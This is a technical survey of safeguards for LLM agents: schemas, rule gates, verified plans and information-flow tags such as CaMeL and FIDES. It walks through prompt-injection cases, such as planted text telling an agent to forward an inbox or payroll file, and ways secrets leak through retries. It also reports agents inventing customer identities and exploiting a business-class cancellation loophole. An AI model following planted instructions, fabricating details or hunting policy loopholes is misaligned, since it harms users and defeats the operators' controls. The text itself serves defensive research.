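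Developers also worry that strict formats make models reason worse. Lee and colleagues tested six models with downloadable weights, which answered 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the software also enforced the format through masking. Most of the drop came from asking for the format. When the models answered freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in 2.

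Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions masking cannot reduce accuracy at all. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and assume that the grammar allows the correct answer. With a mask, the probability of that answer is

*P*(answer) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ),

where *P*(answer) is its probability without a mask and each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No *Z* is above 1, so the result is at least *P*(answer). In the example with A and B, a correct answer that begins with B is exactly as likely with masking as without. It does worse only in comparison with discarding invalid outputs and trying again, so the theorem is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. Nor does it conflict with the small loss that Lee and colleagues measured, because their mask also covered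 the reasoning, and they gave credit for correct answers in an invalid format.

Grammars that exclude impossible answers can improve accuracy. One task was to give the last letters of four names, so Nguyen and colleagues restricted the answer to four letters. Such restrictions raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the schema and on how many tokens the model can use. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve hard mathematics problems inside a long JSON structure, with fields for the known values, the approach and each checked step. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same model with a simpler schema and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, or 7 problems out of 133.

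Fan's most relevant result for agents is that GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but only 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it filled in the arguments without reasoning first. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that methods which let the model reason first cannot help if the system requires structure from the first token. An agent should therefore reason in free text before the constrained call. This does not weaken the guarantee, provided the harness acts only on the call. Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy the strongest agents would lose.

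*The Constraint Tax* (2026) says that for small models, a wrong answer that fits the schema is more worrying than invalid JSON. The same concern applies to agents, because a harness can catch a malformed payment but will carry out a well-formed payment of the wrong amount.

### What a valid call can still do

A grammar or schema can guarantee that a finished call has the right form, that each argument has its declared type, and that certain arguments come from a fixed set. The last guarantee matters most for safety. If "delete" is not a permitted tool name, no finished call can name it, however persuasive an injected instruction is and whatever the model's aims are. These guarantees depend on the decoding software, which often belongs to the company that hosts the model, so the harness should parse and check each call again.

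These checks don't ensure that a payment is correct. Suppose the plumber's invoice is a forgery and gives a thief's account number. The assistant then calls transfer with a well-formed account identifier and the amount 240, and every type check passes. Restricting the recipient to saved payees would stop this theft, but the assistant could still pay the 240 to Ana by mistake. With 20 saved payees and whole amounts from 1 to 500, the schema accepts 10,000 transfers, and perhaps only one of them is what the user wants. Agent-C could require the recipient and amount to match an unpaid invoice, but someone would have to keep a reliable record of genuine invoices.

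Free-text fields allow far more. Such a field accepts any of the roughly 10³⁹⁵ messages of 200 characters that can be typed on an ordinary keyboard, including an extract from the payroll file, a lie to a client, and a request that Ana herself pay the thief. Nguyen and colleagues suggest masking prohibited words or patterns, but the model can often express the same content in other words.

Nguyen and colleagues use unrestricted text fields when they want to enforce only the format, because such fields can never exclude the correct answer. An unrestricted field also cannot exclude a harmful answer, so removing "delete" from the list of tools achieves very little if the assistant can still write any command into a tool called run_command.

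## Experiments with rules on tool calls and plans

A schema can check the form of a call to run_command, but whether the call is acceptable depends on what the command does, what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier. Rules on tool calls can take all of this into account. Researchers have tested such rules on working agents, with conflicting results on whether an agent can still finish its task after a gate blocks one of its calls.

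### Triggers, checks and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. Their rule for money transfers looks like this:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent proposes a transfer, the software runs the function is_to_family_member. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the recipient is not a family member, the software pauses and asks the user whether to go ahead. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a predefined action, or ask the language model to reconsider. Asking the model to reconsider offers little protection against a misaligned model, because the same model chooses what to do instead.

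A rule's conditions are ordinary Python functions, and the rule is only as exact as those functions. One rule for a household robot lets it pour liquid only into objects on a safe list, such as houseplants. A program can check this exactly if the object is correctly identified. If no rule applies to an action, the action goes ahead, even if it is hazardous.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent. The rules cut the share of hazardous instructions that a household robot's agent carried out from as much as 79%, depending on the category, to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent tried to run, and kept a simulated car within the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds.

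However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The pouring rule alone covers 96 of the 250 household hazards. The experiment therefore shows that short rules can express known hazards and that software can enforce them with little overhead, but it provides little evidence about hazards the rule writers had not seen.

### Permissions for a single task

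An email assistant needs different permissions for "summarise my unread mail" and "send Ana an update". *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a separate policy for each task. Each policy lists allowed and forbidden calls, with conditions on their arguments. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could control. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Those tasks are to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the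 model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to that name.

The solver Z3 compares each new policy with the old one, using the same kind of query as OpenShell's containment check. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. Suppose one of the recent messages contains planted text telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes policies adds send_email as a result, the solver detects the addition, and the change has to wait for approval. The approver still has to tell a malicious request from a legitimate one, because the permissions to post to Slack and to email a stranger both originate in text that the agent has read, and the solver shows only that each would widen the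 policy.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the policies and 1.0% with them. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the policies cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the software simulated a careless user by automatically approving every wider policy. The theorem therefore provided no guarantee, and the improvement came from a language model, GPT-4o, writing sensible policies. Keeping the first policy fixed left 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks successful, and having a person review the policies reduced this to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so such reviews may be practical.

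*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that handwritten policies remain error-prone, and that planted text may lead the update mechanism to relax them. The solver's check addresses the risk of relaxed policies if someone reviews the wider policies, but it does not address errors in handwritten ones. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission. For example, a product page might persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, and the agent would then make only the calls its task requires.

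### A language model as the checker

Few of these tests followed a blocked agent through a long conversation. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, did so on τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks that Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C. They ran two small models with downloadable weights, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks. Each model worked in three arrangements:

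- The model calls tools directly.
- The model plans, proposes a call and then checks the proposal for general mistakes, using a separate prompt for each role.
- The same, but the checking prompt also contains the company's policy.

The checker, which Sah and colleagues call a verifier, is the same small model with a different prompt, and it does not evaluate any formal rule. When it rejects a call, it returns a reason, and the agent tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepts the last proposed call anyway so that the conversation can continue. Sah and colleagues ran each arrangement three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

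A script then searched each episode for violations: changing an account before checking the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's consent, or using invented details. The table compares the direct arrangement with the one whose verifier had the policy. "Any success" includes tasks completed with a violation.

| Model and tasks | Any success, no verifier → verifier | Safe success, no verifier → verifier |
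|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The highest safe success rate in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the verifier that lacked the policy. Setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as those without one, and the paper's title refers to this extra token use.

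In the table, safe success was close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one. This does not support the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, for which Dantas and colleagues cite this study. They also suggest that blocked agents search for other unsafe routes, but the violations did not depend on blocking. In one episode without a verifier, a shop customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this identity, the agent changed the order, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

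Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, yet invented details appeared in 93.7% of that model's shop episodes. The last proposal was accepted after three rejections, but this explains little of the discrepancy because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier. About 290 of those 1,980 episodes ended in an unsafe success, and the verifier had presumably approved the violation in most of these cases. The interception rate is therefore a poor measure of how many violations the verifier prevented.

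The recovery figures also need careful interpretation. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks after a block, but it completed only 23.3% of all airline tasks in that arrangement. In the shop, the rate after a block was near zero, though one of the near-zero figures comes from just three rejections. Across all episodes with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection and no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. A rejection alone was therefore associated with only a slightly lower chance of success, and most of the failures had other causes. Episodes with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded 7.7% of the time.

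Sah and colleagues propose an exact check that every identifier in a tool call appeared earlier in the session, to prevent the agent from inventing details. The check requires a record of where each value came from, but no judgement about whether the agent is behaving well.

### Checking a plan before it runs

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use exact rules throughout, and apply them to a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. Their system starts with a contract for each tool. The contract has a precondition, which a call's arguments must meet, and a postcondition, which the result must meet. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. Separate policy rules constrain sequences of calls. One airline rule is:

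for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call *d* that checks the same reservation for flown flights, and *d* returned "none flown".

The agent's model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, which is a set of steps joined by transitions, each with a condition called a guard. The plan can follow a transition only when its guard is true. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a reservation, and company policy allows this within 24 hours of booking. The model might write this plan:

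1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation and stop.

The software translates the plan into Dafny and checks three things. First, every call must meet its tool's precondition, given what the earlier steps establish. Second, the plan must never get stuck. At step 3, the two guards, "24 or less" and "more than 24", cover every possible number, so the plan can always continue. Third, every path through the plan must satisfy every policy rule.

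The plan above fails the third check. To test the rule about flown flights, the translation keeps a separate log for each relevant kind of call, recording each call's position, arguments and result. On the path through step 4, the logs contain a cancellation but no flown-flight check. The rule requires a matching check before the cancellation, so Dafny reports an error. The software reports the failed rule to the model, which tries again, up to eight times. A correct plan would add the missing check after step 1 and refuse if any flight has been flown.

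Long plans are harder to get right, so He and colleagues give the model verified plans for standard procedures, such as cancellations and refunds, that it can insert as single steps. With GPT-5.4-mini, this raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

An agent may not follow its verified plan, and some plans never pass verification. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the rules, using the record of calls so far. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-flight check, the monitor blocks the call, and the agent sees what is missing and which steps of the plan remain. The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule, for instance to look up a second reservation that the customer mentions. A stricter mode permits only the calls in the plan.

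Checking whole plans also helps with liveness properties, which a gate that decides one call at a time cannot enforce. For example, one rule requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and the verifier can reject a plan that leaves out the read. If the agent departs from an approved plan and stops before reading the file, the monitor can only report the omission.

### Results on 207 tasks

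He and colleagues tested the system on 50 airline tasks, 114 shop tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as editing documents and managing files. They used four models and compared the system with an unguarded agent, a language-model judge and two monitors, including AgentSpec, that check rules without a verified plan. No run with the full system violated a rule. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models.

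| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Safe success, no guard | Safe success, best alternative | Safe success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

When an agent completes a task with Soteria, it does so without a violation. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 8 of the 43 tasks with Soteria. It completed 13 without a guard, but 8 of those involved a violation. How much a violation matters depends on the rule. For example, failing to read back a file is a violation, but the file may still be correct.

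As with Agent-C, the experiment counts breaches of the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor guarantees zero violations. The count therefore shows that the software worked as designed, but it does not measure harms that the rules omit. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

The higher success rates are more informative, although part of the gain reflects competence rather than safety. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered all the information it needed for a shop task and then transferred the customer to a human. It made a change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified the change, it made the change every time. The plans cost more in conversations, where the model writes a new one at each turn. An airline task cost $0.80 on average with the guard and $0.32 without it. Toolathlon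 tasks need only one plan, and they became cheaper with the guard.

Each main result comes from running every task once. He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks five times, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight. The safe success rate averaged 50.8% with Soteria, 48.0% with AgentSpec and 35.2% without a guard. The 95% confidence intervals for Soteria and AgentSpec overlap, so the experiment does not establish that verified plans help this model more than ordinary rules do. Both intervals lie entirely above the unguarded agent's.

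### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference between the two studies' results existed before any guard blocked an action. Unguarded agents achieved safe success on 0% to 2.6% of tasks in Sah and colleagues' study, and on 20% to 52% of the airline and shop tasks in He and colleagues' study, which used very different models and a later version of the benchmark. An agent that already fails three-quarters of its tasks has little chance of finding a compliant way to finish after a rejection.

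The studies also define violations differently. Sah and colleagues count any invented identifier, whereas He and colleagues count breaches of their formal rules. A rule requiring a successful customer lookup before any account change would allow the "John Doe" episode, because the lookup succeeded.

The kind of checker matters too. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own actions on the airline tasks, it committed 11 violations, the same number as without a guard, while the exact monitor allowed none. *VerAct* (Nguyen) reports a similar contrast over 28,080 episodes with four models. Having language models verify their own actions reduced performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. A separate symbolic checker allowed no violations, and the agents succeeded in 80.1% of episodes. Many company policies consist mostly of conditions on order and arithmetic,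 which an exact program can check easily.

The feedback an agent gets after a rejection may also matter. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* describes a checker for robots that explains why a plan is unsafe, so that the language model can repair it. Soteria adds the remaining steps of a plan. But Sah and colleagues' agents rarely succeeded even though their verifier also gave reasons, so explanations alone are not enough for weak models.

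He and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time on the airline tasks, which also allows a direct test of whether blocking reduces safe success. Adding the monitor to an agent that already had verified plans raised safe success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Agent-C's exact rules also raised safe success for every model in the results given earlier. However, AgentSpec's rules slightly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's safe success on the airline tasks, from 30% to 26%. Blocking by exact rules still usually helps an agent that is capable enough to try something else.

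### Translating requirements into rules

All of these systems need someone to write correct rules, and this is now a greater obstacle than enforcing them. He and colleagues needed a few hours per benchmark to write 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model produced the first drafts, and the researchers then went through the written policy clause by clause. These benchmarks have short policies and a fixed set of tools, so a real company would probably need longer.

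A rule can be well formed and still mean the wrong thing. If the translation of the cancellation rule leaves out the words "the same reservation", an agent can check one reservation for flown flights and cancel another. If the translation leaves out the required result of the check, the agent can learn that the customer has already flown and cancel anyway. Dafny would accept plans that do either, and the monitor would allow them.

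In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues identify this translation step as the main bottleneck. Their clearest figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark that asks models to translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. A tool that checks only whether a translation is well formed would accept many that are wrong, and any proof based on them would give false assurance. Planetarium tests planning problems, not safety rules, and GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are a poor estimate of how often current models would mistranslate a company's policy.

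The evidence in this field is generally thin. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of nine main claims and give seven the lowest grade, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Most of those claims rest on a single study in a narrow setting. Only one person did the review's original screening, and a repeat search found ten suitable studies that the first had missed although they were already available.

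Rules written by models can be too narrow or too broad. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules, and these caught 87.3% of the risky programs in new test cases. Some of the rest got through because o1 protected only the files named in its examples, not similar ones. For the household robot, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which stopped the robot from watering plants. For the car, it applied a speed limit for fog and rain to the fast lane only. A human reviewer could easily spot the ban on pouring, but would notice the missing files only by thinking of them independently.

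Rules that people have checked can also have loopholes. The airline's policy lets customers cancel a business-class booking at any time. In one unguarded run, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked this run because the agent never checked for flown flights. However, its two cancellation rules accept any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both. A capable agent under pressure to complete tasks could find such loopholes without any hidden aim, and a misaligned one could search for them deliberately.

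### Finding hazards before writing rules

Even a perfect translation of a company's policy omits any harm that the policy does not mention. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for such harms systematically by adapting System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk industries for identifying how accidents can arise from interactions between parts that each work correctly.

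The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, with tools to list events, change an event and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the other participants, giving the appointment as the reason. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as intended.

The analysis would proceed as follows for this agent:

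1. List the people affected. They include the user and everyone invited to the user's meetings.
2. List what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the other participants value prompt notice of changes.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as the exposure of private information or late news of a change.
4. Identify what the agent could do to cause each loss, such as copying details of one event into an email about another.
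5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
6. Turn each requirement into a rule that software can check.

The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data. Only people invited to an event may see its details, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain information that its recipient is not allowed to see. The requirement for prompt notice becomes a rule about order, which says that the agent must email every participant immediately after each change. As with payment confirmations, a gate cannot make the agent write these emails.

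Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups, which forbid an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Users confirm only decisions that could cause a real loss, since people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Because the rules also depend on knowing which data is private and which tools can send it outside, the researchers propose that every tool declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and how trustworthy its output is. A false declaration would undermine the rules, so the researchers suggest using only tools from trusted suppliers or certifying the declarations.

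The same steps could expose the flaw in the payment assistant's daily cap, which applies to each recipient separately. If the loss is "the user's money goes to a thief", the fourth step is to list every way the agent could cause it, and one obvious way is to spread payments over many accounts. The requirement would then be a limit on the day's total across all recipients. But if the people applying the method overlook an affected group or an unusual route to a loss, no rule will cover it, and the later steps won't reveal the omission.

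So far the evidence for the method comes from an Alloy model of the calendar agent. Alloy is a tool that searches all possible runs up to a fixed length. It quickly found runs that leaked private data when the model had no rules, but found none after the rules were added. The agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants under the rules. Doshi and colleagues have not tested the method on a working agent, or measured whether it finds more hazards than an experienced engineer would. They also restrict it to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that can do almost anything.

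## Experiments with tracking where data comes from

To enforce a rule such as "no email may contain details that its recipient is not allowed to see", the gate needs a record of where an email's text came from. Information-flow labels provide this record, and researchers have built several agents around them, mainly to defend against prompt injection. Instructions planted in an email or a web page can work because the model receives that text in the same stream as its user's request.

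### CaMeL's two models and its interpreter

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant's work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, adds tags that follow the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

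1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not read any email, file or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or an address.
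4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, a short policy function inspects the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm.

Suppose the user tells the assistant to "send the report to the address in the notes". The privileged model might write this program:

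```
notes   = read_file("notes.txt")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", notes)
report  = read_file("report.pdf")
send_email(address, report)
```

Other people can edit the notes, so the interpreter tags them as untrusted. The quarantined model finds Ana's address, which inherits the untrusted tag. The report's tag lists the user and Ana as permitted readers. At the last line, a policy compares the recipient with the permitted readers and allows the email.

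Suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send the payroll file to a stranger. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes, and no line of the program touches the payroll file, so the instruction cannot make the assistant send it. The instruction may still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address. If it does, the policy blocks the email because the stranger is not permitted to read the report.

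A different policy might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. It would also block the email to Ana, because both addresses came from the same file and so carry the same tag. A tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct, so if the interpreter asks the user to confirm, the user has to notice which address is wrong.

CaMeL relies on the privileged model being honest. For example, its policy for changing a password allows the change if the new password comes from a trusted source. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version of the tags, any value the privileged model writes directly into the program counts as trusted, so a misaligned model could satisfy this policy by choosing the password itself. Rules about permitted readers would still limit where such a model could send data. But CaMeL mainly protects an honest model from manipulation, whereas Moon and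 Varshney's theorem covers every model.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Other researchers later measured lower rates. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 of the same 97. The tests were set up differently, and *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, so the results do not establish a single figure for how much the method reduces task completion.

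The policies themselves cause much of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to pay a bill. The policies are meant to prevent a file's contents from influencing the agent in this way, and the tags cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

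### Flows that the tags miss

Garby and colleagues also found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first is that it does not account for the parts of a program that do not run. Suppose a program sets a variable to "ordinary" and changes it to "high" only if a secret salary exceeds a threshold. CaMeL tags the variable as secret only when it makes the change. If the salary does not exceed the threshold, the variable keeps its public tag, and the program may send "ordinary" to anyone. The recipient then learns that the salary does not exceed the threshold.

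The second gap is outside the interpreter, in the software loop that reruns a program after a failure. A secret can affect whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret. The tags do not cover this loop, so enough attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Tallam and Miller list further omissions. CaMeL trusts the user's request, even if the user has pasted in text from a stranger. It does not check what it shows the user, so a summary may repeat a planted instruction that the user then follows. The time a program takes, or the number of times it repeats a harmless request, can also reveal a secret.

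CaMeL has no theorem stating which flows it prevents. Garby and colleagues therefore designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. They proved in Lean that all programs in the language satisfy a form of noninterference, which means that changing a secret input does not change the probabilities of the public outputs, leaving aside whether the program finishes. Programmers can override the trust labels, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find. Label tracking also blocks some harmless runs, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier result that a monitor of single runs cannot detect hidden dependence without false alarms.

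The proofs cover the interpreter that calls the model, so no separate implementation has to be checked against them. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

### FIDES and the cost of cautious labels

CaMeL's model plans the whole task in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, in which the model instead chooses each tool call after the last one returns, as agents usually do. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it, and combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

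FIDES cannot determine exactly which parts of its input a language model used, so it treats each output as depending on all of them. This over-approximation of data flow records every direct flow that took place, along with some that did not. Once an untrusted email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential call. When Costa and colleagues applied such checks to an ordinary agent, the share of messaging tasks it completed fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

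FIDES reduces this loss by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send the three latest emails to Ben on Slack, the model calls the mail tool, receives a variable's name, and passes that name to the messaging tool. The emails have not influenced the choice of tool or recipient, so a policy can allow the call even though the message contains untrusted text.

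Some tasks require the model to know something about the hidden data, such as whether a set of emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can put that question to a separate model without tools and use constrained decoding to restrict the answer to yes or no. The emails can then add only one bit to the conversation, and a policy may permit that risk. An attacker can still control that bit by sending a false meeting request.

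The table shows the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both have policy checks. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, FIDES completed 50%, against 84% for the basic agent without checks. Part of this loss occurred because GPT-4o had difficulty using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models will help less with banking and messaging, where over 40% of tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads.

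Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks, and none against either with checks. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. An email that makes the assistant send an empty summary would therefore not count as a successful attack.

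The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of data, not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. A scheduling assistant could still reveal a confidential interview through the time slot it offers. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because once an agent had called a tool that may read private data, it could not call any tool that may have a publicly visible effect.

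FIDES can also use a lot of tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

### Checking CaMeL's program before it runs

CaMeL detects a violation only when the program reaches the forbidden call, when the earlier steps have already run. Its policies also cannot easily require that something happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore built CaMeLoT, which checks the program before it runs.

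For the program that sends the report, CaMeLoT would treat each line as a step and mark the address as tainted, because it comes from the quarantined model. One of the rules might be:

on every path through the program, whenever it calls send_email, the recipient comes from a trusted source.

A model checker, a tool that examines every path through a finite model, finds that the last line breaks this rule. CaMeLoT sends a description of the failing path to the privileged model, which rewrites the program before any tool has opened the notes. But the rewritten program can satisfy both the rule and this request only if it can get the address from a trusted source, such as the user.

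CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, such as a rule that every incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed to a specialist. It rejects a program if any path opens a ticket and then ends without doing either. Soteria has the same advantage over a gate that decides one call at a time, because it checks complete plans.

Less information is available before a program runs, so CaMeLoT has to over-approximate more than CaMeL does. A calendar entry's description may be trusted if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT cannot determine the author in advance, so it marks the description as tainted. It also analyzes both branches of every condition, even if one can never run. It fully reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on trust, and it leaves most checks on permitted readers to CaMeL.

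Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no planted instructions. Both systems completed the same 42 tasks and blocked the same 17. The blocks were false alarms from the user's point of view, because no attacker was involved. On another 22 tasks, both systems allowed a program that failed to do what the user wanted. Their results differed on the remaining 16.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote seven programs for a security analyst's assistant, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules but does not measure how often real programs break them.

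CaMeLoT can also turn the user's request into rules, so it can reject a program that leaves out something the user asked for. A language model selects from a fixed set of rule types, and ordinary code writes the formulas. All the formulas were well formed, but the model identified exactly the right set of required actions in only 85 of the 97 tasks.

### Passing data between agents

When an assistant delegates work to other agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied a coordinating agent that asks one agent to look up records and another to send messages. The coordinator's interpreter tags the records as untrusted, but its program then copies them into the instruction for the messaging agent. That agent treats the instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the untrusted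 text and writes a program based on it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their theorem covers systems in which one agent can call others as tools and at least one ordinary tool returns untrusted data. They assume that a user can ask an agent to call one tool and pass the result to another. In any such system, some request leads one agent to put untrusted data into another's instruction.

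Multi-CaMeL divides each call to another agent into a message and a set of variables. For example, the message might be "Send the provided content to the recipient", with the records to be sent in a variable. The second agent's privileged model reads only the message, and the interpreter refuses any message that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their tags when they pass to the second agent.

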